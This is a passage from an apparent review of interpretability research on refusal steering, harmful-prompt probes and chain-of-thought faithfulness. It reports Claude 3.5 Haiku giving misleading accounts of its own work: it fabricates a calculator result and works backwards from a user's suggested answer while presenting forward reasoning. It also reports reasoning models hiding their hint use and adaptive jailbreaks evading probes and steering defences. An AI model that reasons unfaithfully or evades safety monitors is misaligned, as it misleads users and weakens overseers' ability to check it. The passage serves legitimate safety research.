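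Careful feature selection also helped in a test unrelated to refusal. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used AxBench, a benchmark that scores how well a method makes a model include a given concept in its replies. SAEs had done poorly on it in earlier work. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to concepts using tagged posts from Stack Exchange instead of automatically written labels. Steering then came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, on several subjects, but still did worse than asking the model to include the concept. They describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, which makes it more useful for research than for products.

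### DeepMind's test of SAE probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published research notes on whether SAEs help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They counted a prompt as harmful even if a jailbreak had stopped the model from refusing it.

The researchers compared two kinds of probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. An ordinary linear probe can use the whole activation vector *x*, while a sparse SAE probe can use only *k* features:

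$$s_{\text{linear}} = u^{\top} x + b, \qquad s_{\text{SAE}} = \sum_{i \in K} v_i\, f_i(x) + b, \quad |K| = k$$

Training sets the weights *u* and *v* from prompts that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. Smith and colleagues expected the linear probe to do better on familiar data, since it can use more information. But they thought the SAE probe might do better on unfamiliar data, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental differences between the two sets of prompts.

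They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts, taking harmful requests from one collection and ordinary instructions from another. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks. Some harmless prompts contained the text of a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as the number of words in it. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 prompts from other collections, with different jailbreaks and different innocent tasks.

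The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 on unfamiliar data. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. A single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data well. With about 20 features, the SAE probe did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected.

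Fine-tuning the original Gemma Scope SAEs on conversations that included the model's replies closed only about half the gap. Training new SAEs from scratch on chat data gave similar results, as did adding the probe's own harmful prompts to the fine-tuning data. A shortage of chat data can therefore explain only part of the failure.

Another part of the problem is that the SAE loses information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activations, performance barely changed on familiar data but fell by 0.048 on unfamiliar data, or by 0.039 with the fine-tuned SAE. The SAE therefore seems to discard something that matters for recognising harm in new kinds of prompt. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gives a reason to expect such gaps. In a synthetic test with known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of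 the features, even though these SAEs explained about 71 per cent of the variance.

Smith and colleagues also consider a more basic explanation, that the model doesn't represent "harmful intent" as a simple combination of a few concepts. In that case, even a perfect SAE would need many features to detect it. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

The SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in the training data. A feature for question marks separated the two sets of training prompts well, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers then removed differences of this kind, which probably improved the linear probe too. The comparison therefore understates what the SAEs contributed, although the researchers think simpler methods would have found the same problems.

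### Why DeepMind reduced its SAE research

The team wrote that these results alone would not have changed its plans. But other projects had found similar problems with SAEs in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested probes on many datasets and found that SAEs sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same researchers write that good results for SAEs repeatedly encouraged them, but the advantage disappeared when they found a stronger baseline.

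Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it should be easier to find important tasks where they outperform other methods. They therefore gave basic SAE research a lower priority and turned to subjects such as comparing models before and after training and studying models that reason before they answer. They still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating unexplained behaviour, and the release of Gemma Scope 2 nine months later is consistent with this.

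Some evidence does support using features for detection. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that refusal features help linear probes recognise unfamiliar jailbreaks in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Its features were selected by their estimated effect on refusal, whereas DeepMind selected those that best separated the labelled prompts. Selecting by effect may have excluded some features that reflected only accidental differences between the prompts. However, DeepMind's linear probe was already nearly perfect on its test, so only a harder test could show a benefit from features.

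Linear probes also take very little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. On a fixed set of jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, probes were about as robust as classifiers made by fine-tuning whole models.

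### Why both results can hold

A detector needs information about the request, while steering needs a direction that changes the reply. A linear probe might therefore recognise harmful requests perfectly using a direction that has little effect on refusal when added to the activations. A set of features can also restore refusals without identifying every harmful prompt.

Losing information is also a bigger problem for detection than for steering. If the SAE has no feature for some sign of harm, an SAE probe can't use that sign. CC-Delta keeps the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reproduce, so the model can still use it. CC-Delta only needs enough good features to push the model towards refusal.

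The baselines differ just as much, and CAA is much easier to improve on than the linear probe. The probe is trained directly to separate harmful from harmless prompts, and it almost reached the maximum score in DeepMind's test. CAA takes a simple average, which isn't optimized to restore refusals or preserve other abilities.

DeepMind's result is therefore no reason to doubt that CC-Delta works, but it raises the question of whether steering is the right defence. A developer who can detect harmful requests with little compute can refuse them without changing the model's activations on harmless ones. Assogba and colleagues didn't compare CC-Delta with a linear probe that blocks requests. Their nearest comparison was with OpenAI's moderation service, which did better than CC-Delta unless the developer would accept a larger loss of usefulness.

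### Attacks that adapt to the model

The main test used the same twelve types of jailbreak for every model. Assogba and colleagues also used an attack that adjusts its prompts in response to the model's replies. The table gives safety scores with the drop in each measure of usefulness capped at 10 or 25 points. In the last column, the moderation service screened the model's replies.

| Model | No defence | CAA (10) | CC-Delta (10) | CAA (25) | CC-Delta (25) | Moderation of replies |
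|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 22.0 | 24.4 | 29.6 | 48.4 | 67.5 | 41.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.4 | 21.8 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 34.1 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3 | 18.3 | 32.0 | 18.3 | 66.7 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3 | 21.1 | 36.4 | 27.5 | 62.9 | 41.3 |

CC-Delta again beat CAA throughout, by a wide margin at the higher limit. But with a loss of at most 10 points, every model using CC-Delta was much less safe against this attack than it had been against the fixed attacks with no defence. Moderation did better than CC-Delta at that limit on all four models, though it also stopped far fewer attacks than before. The attack wasn't designed to get around the features CC-Delta uses, so a more targeted one might be even more effective.

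Linear probes have the same weakness. *Before the Last Token* (2026) found that probes that read only the last token of a prompt missed some harmful requests inside jailbreaks. On those prompts, the activations had moved away from the direction that separates plain harmful requests from harmless ones. DeepMind's probe may have avoided this partly because its training data included jailbreaks.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe on raw activations blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 that an adaptive attack had altered. Neither SAE steering nor a linear probe is reliable enough to be the only defence against someone deliberately trying to evade it. DeepMind's near-perfect score on unfamiliar prompts doesn't measure reliability against such attempts.

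## Faithful and unfaithful arithmetic in Claude 3.5 Haiku

To judge whether a chain of thought is faithful, researchers need to know something about the computation behind the answer. Earlier studies mostly inferred this by changing the prompt or the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changed. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to look for the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku on three short arithmetic problems.

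In all three problems, Haiku has to multiply a number by 5 and round the result down to a whole number, an operation called "floor". The prompts also include an instruction to think step by step but be brief. In each reply, Haiku writes a decimal that begins with 0.8, and the researchers traced the graph back from the 8.

| Problem | Answer suggested by the user | Haiku's value for the first step | Main features behind the 8 |
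|---|---|---|---|
| floor(5 × √0.64) | 4 | 0.8 | The number 64, taking a square root, "the square root of 64 is 8" |
| floor(5 × cos(23423)) | None | −0.8939, "using a calculator" | Zero, and decimals that begin with zero |
| floor(5 × cos(23423)) | 4 | 0.8 | The numbers 4 and 5, dividing by 5, "4 divided by 5 is 0.8" |

### The square root and the calculator

In the first reply, Haiku says that the square root of 0.64 is 0.8 and that 5 times 0.8 is 4, then confirms the user's answer. The graph is consistent with the first step. Features for the number 64 and for taking a square root activate a feature for √64 = 8, which leads to the output "8". The user had suggested the right answer, but the researchers concluded that Haiku's reasoning didn't come from the suggestion.

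The reply matches the graph only in a general way, because it mentions taking a square root but not how Haiku computed it. A separate example suggests that a more detailed account might have been wrong. Haiku correctly answered 95 when asked for 36 + 59, and when asked how, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The graph instead showed two parallel routes, one estimating that the sum was near 92 and the other working out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do arithmetic by a different process. Haiku gave this explanation after its answer, so it wasn't a chain of thought.

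The second reply is plainly unfaithful. Haiku had no calculator, and it can't directly work out the cosine of a number as large as 23,423. But it reported a calculator result of −0.8939, multiplied it by 5 and rounded down to −5. The true cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making up an answer without caring whether it is true. In the graph, they found features for decimals that begin with zero but no sign of a real calculation.

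### Working backwards from the user's answer

The third prompt is the same as the second, except that the user claims to have worked out the answer by hand as 4 and wants to be sure. Haiku first writes that a cosine lies between −1 and 1, so 5 times the cosine lies between −5 and 5. It then gives the cosine as about 0.8 and the product as about 4, and tells the user that their calculation was right.

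The graph shows the calculation running in the opposite direction. To end at 4 after multiplying by 5, Haiku needs a number *x* such that

$$5x = 4, \qquad x = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8$$

The features for 4 come from the user's suggested answer, and those for 5 come from both the problem and Haiku's remark about multiplying by 5. These features, together with others for dividing by 5 and solving an equation, activate a feature for 4 divided by 5 being 0.8, which promotes the output "8". Haiku then writes out the multiplication as if it had started from the cosine.

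The choice of exactly 0.8 also fits this account. Because the problem rounds down, any cosine from 0.8 up to just below 1 would have given the user's answer, but exact division gives 0.8. A mistake about units wouldn't explain the number, since the cosine of 23,423 degrees is about 0.92.

*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) distinguishes unfaithful reasoning from motivated reasoning, which is biased towards a conclusion fixed in advance. Haiku's reply to the third prompt is both unfaithful and motivated. If Haiku had written that it was using 0.8 because this would produce the user's answer, its reasoning would have been faithful but still motivated. The calculator reply is unfaithful but not motivated, because the prompt gave Haiku no answer to aim for.

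*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) treats Anthropic's findings as evidence that a chain of thought was never really the model's own reasoning, and that the model produces this text after the real computation, alongside it or only partly through it. The arithmetic cases don't support a claim this broad. In the square root problem, the written step matches the graph. Even in the third problem, the graph shows Haiku using its written remark about multiplying by 5, although the rest of the text misdescribes the computation.

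### Suppressing features and changing the hint

Lindsey and colleagues tested the third graph by suppressing five groups of features one at a time: those for 4, for 5, for dividing by 5, for the result 0.8 and for the output "8". They set each group to minus five times its original activation. Features further along the path became less active each time, as expected from the graph. As in Ameisen and colleagues' experiments, the way the intervention works nearly guarantees some of these effects, so the changes in Haiku's output are better evidence.

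Without intervention, Haiku had a 67 per cent probability of writing "8" after the decimal point. The interventions reduced this to 9 per cent or less in all five experiments. In three of them, "4" became the most likely output, with a probability of 80 to 97 per cent. In the other two, the most likely outputs were "9" and "3". We would expect Haiku to write 0.4 if it copied the user's 4 without dividing it, but a disrupted model might also repeat a number already in the prompt.

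These experiments show that all five groups contribute to the 8. They are less precise than the swap that made Haiku answer "Sacramento", because when a group is suppressed, we can predict only that Haiku will move away from 0.8. If the features for 4 had been replaced with features for 3, we could have predicted a specific answer, 0.6.

The second check came close to this by changing the prompt instead of the features. The researchers varied the user's suggested answer in both the cosine problem and the square root problem:

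| Suggested answer | Haiku's cosine | Final answer | Haiku's square root | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.8 | 4 |

In the cosine problem, Haiku's value for the cosine was always the suggested answer divided by 5. In the square root problem, the suggested answer affected neither the value nor the final answer. This is the best evidence that the suggested answer determined Haiku's cosine, because it doesn't depend on the transcoder or on unnaturally strong interventions.

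When the user suggested 3, Haiku's final answer was correct, but only because the user happened to be right. The cosine value it gave, 0.6, was still wrong. Grading only the final answer would have missed this error.

In the square root replies, when the user suggested 2 or 3, Haiku checked its work and got the same result as before, but still wrote that its original calculation had been incorrect. Lindsey and colleagues call this bizarre. Their description of the case as faithful therefore applies to the step they traced, not to every sentence Haiku wrote about its work.

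The second check also makes it unclear how much the graph added, because anyone who saw the cosines 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 next to the suggested answers could have guessed that Haiku was dividing by 5. With the graph, the researchers could see the division from a single prompt, before they had varied anything. That would be most useful when nobody knows which part of a prompt is influencing the answer. Here the hint was an obvious candidate, so a researcher without a graph would probably have tried changing it anyway.

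Changing the multiplier would test more directly whether Haiku divides the suggested answer by it. If the problem multiplied the cosine by 8 and the user still suggested 4, Haiku should write 0.5 for the cosine. The published checks vary only the suggested answer, so they show that the cosine value Haiku writes changes with the hint, but not that it would also change with the multiplier.

The researchers suggest that Haiku reasons unfaithfully when a question is too hard for it. The comparison fits this idea, since both prompts contained a suggested answer and Haiku relied on it only when it couldn't do the calculation. But one easy problem and one hard one aren't enough to establish a general rule.

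### When a graph shows no calculation

The researchers based their conclusion about the third prompt on the finding that suppressing the features for the hint and the division changed the output. For the calculator reply, they found no calculation to suppress.

A calculation could be missing from the graph because Haiku didn't perform it or because the error nodes hide it. Lindsey and colleagues faced the same uncertainty in their work on rhyming poems. They found that features for a rhyming word can become active before Haiku starts the line that ends with it, but they saw these features in only about half of the poems. They couldn't tell whether Haiku hadn't planned the rhymes in the other poems or the transcoder had missed the plan.

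How much a missing calculation should change our minds depends on how often the tool would reveal a real one. Let *p* be the probability, before seeing the graph, that Haiku did a real calculation, and *d* the probability that the graph would reveal it. If the graph never shows a calculation that didn't happen, the probability after seeing none is

$$P(\text{calculation} \mid \text{none seen}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

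Suppose *p* is 50 per cent. If the graph would reveal a calculation 90 per cent of the time, seeing none lowers the probability that there was one to 9 per cent. If it would reveal one 25 per cent of the time, the probability falls only to 43 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *d* for calculations of this kind. The square root graph shows that the transcoder can capture some arithmetic, but the square root of 64 is a familiar fact, while finding the cosine of 23,423 would take several steps and might use different features.

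Haiku's cosine had the wrong sign and was far from the true value, so any hidden calculation failed. The graph alone couldn't show this. Haiku might still have made an informed guess. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the cosine of a random number is most likely to be close to 1 or −1, and that Haiku could have used this to favour certain digits. For a random angle, the first decimal digit is 9 about 29 per cent of the time, 8 about 12 per cent and 0 about 6 per cent, so 8 is a slightly better guess than a digit picked at random.

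None of this makes the reply faithful, because an informed guess is not a calculator result. It is uncertain what Haiku did instead. Anthropic's summary for general readers accurately says that its techniques reveal "no evidence at all" of the claimed calculation, but a reader could easily take this to mean that the researchers had shown there was no calculation of any kind. In the technical paper, the researchers explicitly say that they can't rule out computations they can't see.

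A graph can also make unfaithful reasoning look faithful if it misses another route to the answer, such as a hint that acts through the error nodes. This is unlikely for the square root problem, because Haiku's answer stayed the same when the suggestions changed. Without such a check, a graph that matches the written reasoning would show that the stated calculation took place, but not that it was the only influence on the answer.

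### A known suspect and an untraced choice

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed the prompts "with a clear guess for what the result might be", and that their experiments therefore don't simulate harder audits in which researchers have no strong expectations. They also call the example somewhat artificial, and propose applying the method to unfaithful reasoning that arises without such a set-up, as in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025). They describe the results as a proof of concept that the method can, in some instances, identify reasoning that misrepresents what the model did.

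An auditor who did not already suspect a particular step would first have to decide which token to trace. In these replies, the first digit of the cosine was an obvious choice because everything after it was simple arithmetic. A long chain of thought can contain many steps that might hide a shortcut, and each graph explains only one token. Understanding a graph takes hours, which is manageable for a prompt of tens of words, but the reasoning of modern models can run to thousands, as Anthropic points out. Lindsey and colleagues suggest looking for internal patterns common to many cases of unfaithful reasoning, which software could detect automatically. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, have since trained probes to do something similar for hinted questions in three open models.

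The third graph also doesn't show why Haiku used the hint. Attention is frozen, so the graph shows the user's 4 entering the calculation but not what made the model attend to it. The researchers conjecture that features for sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user) or for using hints might be involved, but they have no evidence for either.

How to prevent this kind of reply depends on why Haiku uses the 4. If Haiku attends to the 4 because the user believes it, training the model to disagree with users might help. If Haiku uses any available number when it can't do a calculation, training it to state that it can't would be more useful. To tell these apart, researchers could present the 4 as a number from an unrelated problem and see whether Haiku still works backwards from it.

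## Tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness on larger sets of problems

Lindsey and colleagues judged three arithmetic replies by hand. A general test would have to work on any chain of thought. To check one, researchers need many examples already known to be faithful or unfaithful. These examples are hard to get because nobody can directly observe the reasoning that the text is supposed to describe.

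### Hints and edited reasoning

The usual way around this problem is to test behaviour. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it:

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer where the CoT mentions the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

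Suppose a hint changes the answer to 200 of 1,000 questions, and the model mentions the hint in 50 of those 200 replies. The rate is 25 per cent. The other 800 replies don't count, because there is no sign that the hint influenced them.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used six kinds of hint, ranging from a user's suggested answer to information the model had supposedly obtained without authorisation. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 per cent. Both are reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer.

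Ordinary chat models seem to be less faithful than reasoning models. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study that found three reasoning models, including R1, substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, though it tested only hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with people. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* also found reasoning models generally more faithful, but not entirely so. The rate can also depend on whether researchers read a model's thinking or its final answer, since the model may admit to using a hint in one but not the other. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this difference.

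An older approach edits the reasoning instead of the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into chains of thought or paraphrased them, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer despite an inserted mistake, it probably wasn't relying on that reasoning. Models relied heavily on their reasoning for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. Larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

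These tests show that something other than the written reasoning influenced the answer, but not how the model computed it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent rather than how the model works internally. The hint test also finds only influences that the researchers planted. Written reasoning that mentions using the hint would count as faithful even if the rest of it misdescribed how the model reached its answer.

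### Human labels for individual replies

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a collection of individually labelled replies, because a rate for a whole model doesn't show whether a particular reply is faithful. They gave 378 questions on logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two annotators labelled more than 1,000 of the resulting chains of thought.

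The annotators saw the question, the reasoning and the answer, but nothing from inside the model. They looked for two kinds of unfaithfulness. In post-hoc reasoning, the text seems to justify an answer the model had already chosen, for example by discussing only the evidence in its favour. In a spurious reasoning chain, the steps don't really connect to each other or to the answer. The most common sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step.

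The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.81 to 0.97, but only after they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't settle. High agreement also shows only that they applied the same standard to the text. *FaithCoT-Bench* acknowledges that the model's internal reasoning is unobservable and describes the visible signs as a practical substitute for it.

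One published example shows how unreliable this substitute can be. Asked what "coma" originally stood for, a model traced the word to the Greek for deep sleep and concluded, correctly, that it had never stood for anything. The annotators called this unfaithful because they thought the model had overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation, but the reply contains no obvious reversal. Annotators seem just as likely to make the opposite mistake. Haiku's invented cosine of 0.8 led neatly to the user's answer, so an annotator without a graph or a calculator might well have called that reply faithful.

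### Comparing circuits with written sentences

A team with several of the same members then built CIE-Scorer, a detector that uses evidence from inside the model (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*). It represents a chain of thought in two ways, through attribution graphs and through the model's activations on the written sentences, and measures how far apart the two representations are. The team tested it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

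A separate graph for every token would take too much memory, so CIE-Scorer makes one small graph per sentence. It first discards the tokens that the model could predict with the most certainty. It then replaces each remaining token with an alternative, lets the model finish the sentence again, and measures the change:

$$N = \lambda\, D_{\text{meaning}} + (1-\lambda)\, D_{\text{next}}$$

The first *D* is the change in the sentence's meaning, according to a separate language model. The second is the change in Llama's predictions about what comes next, and λ sets the balance between them. CIE-Scorer rescales *N* and the model's uncertainty *H* to run from 0 to 1, and ranks the tokens by

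$$I = N(1 + \beta H)$$

For example, if β is 0.5, a token with *N* = 0.8 and *H* = 0.5 scores 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.0. An equally uncertain token that hardly affects the sentence, with *N* = 0.1, scores 0.125. CIE-Scorer keeps the highest-ranked tokens, traces back from the last of them, and includes only features at the selected positions.

A small neural network then compresses each sentence's graph into a vector. For the written side, CIE-Scorer averages Llama's activations over the sentence at layer 15 and converts the result to a vector of the same size. Each side becomes a graph whose nodes are sentences, with links between consecutive sentences and extra links between similar ones. The final score is the distance between the two graphs:

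$$s = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j,k,l} \left[\alpha\,(A^{\text{ext}}_{ij} - A^{\text{int}}_{kl})^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert x^{\text{ext}}_i - x^{\text{int}}_k \rVert^2\right] \pi_{ik}\,\pi_{jl}$$

Here *x* is a sentence's vector and *A* is the strength of a link. "Ext" marks the written side and "int" the side from the attribution graphs. The weights π pair sentences on the two sides to minimize the distance. The first term compares the links and the second compares the sentences.

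The score measures faithfulness less directly than this description suggests. Both sides of the comparison come from the model's own activations, so the method doesn't check what a sentence claims against what the model computed. If a reply claimed that the model had used a calculator, CIE-Scorer would have no step to check whether it had.

The distance also depends on the human labels, because the researchers trained the networks to minimise

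$$\mathcal{L} = (1-y)\,s + y\,\max(0,\ m - s)$$

where *y* is 1 for a reply that the annotators called unfaithful and 0 for one they called faithful. If *m* is 1 and the distance is 0.3, a faithful reply adds 0.3 to the loss and an unfaithful one adds 0.7. Training therefore pulls the two sides together for replies labelled faithful and pushes them apart for the others. The networks can do this with any pattern that predicts the labels, whether or not it has to do with a mismatch between text and computation.

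Post-hoc reasoning correlated more with differences between the sentences (0.58) than between the links (0.22), while spurious chains showed the reverse (0.24 and 0.61). This supports the interpretation of Shen and colleagues, who expected the pattern because a spurious chain fails in how its steps connect. The training loss uses only the label faithful or unfaithful, so it didn't directly teach CIE-Scorer to distinguish post-hoc reasoning from spurious chains.

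### Scores against simpler detectors

The table gives F1 scores for detecting unfaithful replies from Llama. F1 combines the share of flagged replies that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful replies that the detector flags. The two judges are language models that read only the text. CRV is an earlier detector based on attribution graphs.

| Questions | Adding mistakes | Judge of each step | Judge of the whole reply | CRV | CIE-Scorer |
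|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 47.9 | 59.4 | 77.7 | Out of memory | 60.8 |
| Common misconceptions | 60.7 | 67.3 | 69.7 | 66.7 | 71.5 |
| Algebra | 66.7 | 70.3 | 67.8 | 62.8 | 72.8 |
| Biomedicine | 51.6 | 69.2 | 79.2 | Out of memory | 79.7 |

Shen and colleagues claim the best results on all four sets, but their comparison leaves out the whole-reply judge, whose scores come from *FaithCoT-Bench*. Compared with CIE-Scorer, that judge did far better on logic, was more accurate on algebra (82 per cent against 77) and did almost as well on biomedicine.

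Even this comparison is uncertain. The other baselines, including the random one, have the same scores in both papers, so the researchers probably reused the earlier figures. CIE-Scorer trains on some of the labelled replies, so its test set was probably different. If F1 was calculated for the unfaithful replies, its algebra scores are possible only if at least 31 per cent of the test replies were unfaithful, but the benchmark gives 22 per cent for Llama. Another table in the paper swaps the results for algebra and biomedicine.

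The judge's instructions describe the same kinds of unfaithfulness that the annotators looked for, and the judge can often reproduce their labels from the text alone. The benchmark is therefore poorly suited to showing what internal evidence adds. A graph should help most when a reply reads well but misrepresents the computation, but the annotators would probably have labelled such a reply faithful.

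The researchers tested which parts of CIE-Scorer matter. Accuracy fell by 10 points on average without the network that processes the attribution graphs, and by the same amount when the detector chose tokens only by the model's uncertainty. But none of the variants uses only the activations on the written sentences, without the attribution graphs. That would be the most direct test of whether the graphs help.

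The savings in computation are clearer. CIE-Scorer traced 62 to 69 per cent fewer tokens than CRV and needed about half the memory, so it could handle the two sets on which CRV failed. A detector trained on one subject often worked on another, but transfer to or from algebra was poor, and most F1 scores there were less than half those of a detector trained on the subject being tested.

### Wrong steps and unfaithful steps

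Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV) was originally designed to find mistakes in reasoning. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLPs in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders and made an attribution graph for each reasoning step. They reduced each graph to statistics such as the number of active features, how strongly those features influence the output, and how densely they connect. A classifier then used these statistics, but not what the features represent, to predict whether the step was correct.

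A program checked the steps in arithmetic and true-or-false logic problems. A larger language model labelled the steps in school mathematics problems, and the researchers reviewed many of those labels by hand. CRV had an AUROC of 0.92 on arithmetic, compared with 0.76 for the best other method. It scored 0.76 against 0.59 on logic, and 0.70 against 0.63 on school mathematics.

Probes on the raw activations scored 0.53 to 0.56, barely better than chance. DeepMind found the opposite for harmful prompts, where an ordinary probe beat one that used features. A possible reason is that the probes here used an average over the whole step, which could hide a single wrong digit, but a probe on the last token did slightly worse.

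CRV is still far from a practical checker. When set to catch 95 per cent of wrong steps, it also flags 37 per cent of correct steps in arithmetic and 80 per cent in school mathematics. When the researchers trained it on arithmetic and tested it on school mathematics, its AUROC fell to 0.57, so mistakes in different tasks seem to leave different traces. Training it on all three tasks together restored most of the performance.

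In one case, the graph also helped the researchers correct a mistake. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), Llama correctly added 5 and 9, then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of adding the last 7. A feature for multiplication was unusually active. When they set it to zero, Llama wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another mistake by strengthening a feature, but two cases are too few to tell how often this would work.

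The same example shows why detecting mistakes is different from detecting unfaithfulness. Llama wrote that it was multiplying 7 by 14, and the active multiplication feature suggests that it was, so the step was apparently faithful even though it was wrong. When a user suggested 3 as the answer to the cosine problem, Haiku gave the right answer with unfaithful reasoning. CRV might have caught this because the cosine was wrong, but it could miss a case where the stated steps are all correct and the model didn't use them.

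*FaithCoT-Bench* counts how often correctness and faithfulness come apart across its four models:

| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

The annotators labelled 23 per cent of the replies with right answers as unfaithful, and 52 per cent of those with wrong answers. A wrong answer is still a poor test of unfaithfulness, because a detector that called only the replies with wrong answers unfaithful would agree with the annotators 68 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for one that called every reply faithful. The annotators judged only the text, so these figures don't measure how often it matched the models' internal reasoning.

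### Moving features between runs

CRV and CIE-Scorer look for patterns associated with a label. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, intervened instead. They gave models school mathematics problems in two formats, one with three worked examples before the problem and one with the problem alone. They then copied the activations of some SAE features from the first run into the second:

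$$h_{\text{patch}}[S] = h_{\text{CoT}}[S], \qquad h_{\text{patch}}[\bar{S}] = h_{\text{NoCoT}}[\bar{S}]$$

Here *S* is the set of copied features, and all other features keep their values from the run without examples. The researchers measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. In Pythia-2.8B, copying 20 features usually made the correct answer more likely. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, it did not reliably help and often made the correct answer less likely.

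Chen and colleagues conclude that chain of thought makes reasoning more faithful in sufficiently large models, but their experiment doesn't test this. They took the features from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning to compare with its computation. The worked examples may have helped in other ways, perhaps by showing what an answer should look like. The two models tested are also small base models rather than chat models, and two are too few to establish at what size the effect appears.

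In Pythia-2.8B, swapping in randomly chosen features often helped more than swapping in the features that differed most between the two runs. The researchers take this as a sign that useful information is spread over many features. However, they trained a separate SAE for each prompt format, and the twentieth feature in one SAE has no particular relation to the twentieth in the other. Unless they used the same SAE for both runs, the swap would have mixed unrelated features, which could also explain the result.

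### Do "reasoning features" respond to reasoning?

Other researchers have looked for features that represent reasoning itself. They typically compare a model's activations on worked solutions with those on ordinary text and select the features that differ most. But certain words, such as "wait", "but" and "let", are also typical of worked solutions. A feature that responds only to "wait" would look like a reasoning feature in this comparison, and strengthening it might make the model write more text that sounds like reasoning.

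Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that SAEs tend to find such words because they keep few features active. Suppose that in every worked solution, the activation vector has a part of length 1 along a single direction for "wait". Another part, also of length 1, represents the reasoning. This part varies between solutions and is spread evenly over 100 directions, with about 0.1 along each. An SAE that sets everything below 0.2 to zero would keep the part for "wait" and remove the part that represents the reasoning.

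The paper proves a more general version for an idealised SAE with an L1 penalty, the kind that adds up the activations. If the reasoning part has an average squared length of *b*² and spreads randomly over *n* directions, the share of it that survives is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

where λ is the strength of the penalty. With *b* = 1, *n* = 100 and λ = 0.4, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.2, *u* is 2 and at most 5.4 per cent survives. Ma and colleagues present this as a motivation for their experiments rather than a description of how real SAEs train.

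For their main experiments, they used Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for the 4B and 12B chat models and an SAE for a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they ranked features by the difference between average activations on reasoning and other text, divided by their typical spread:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

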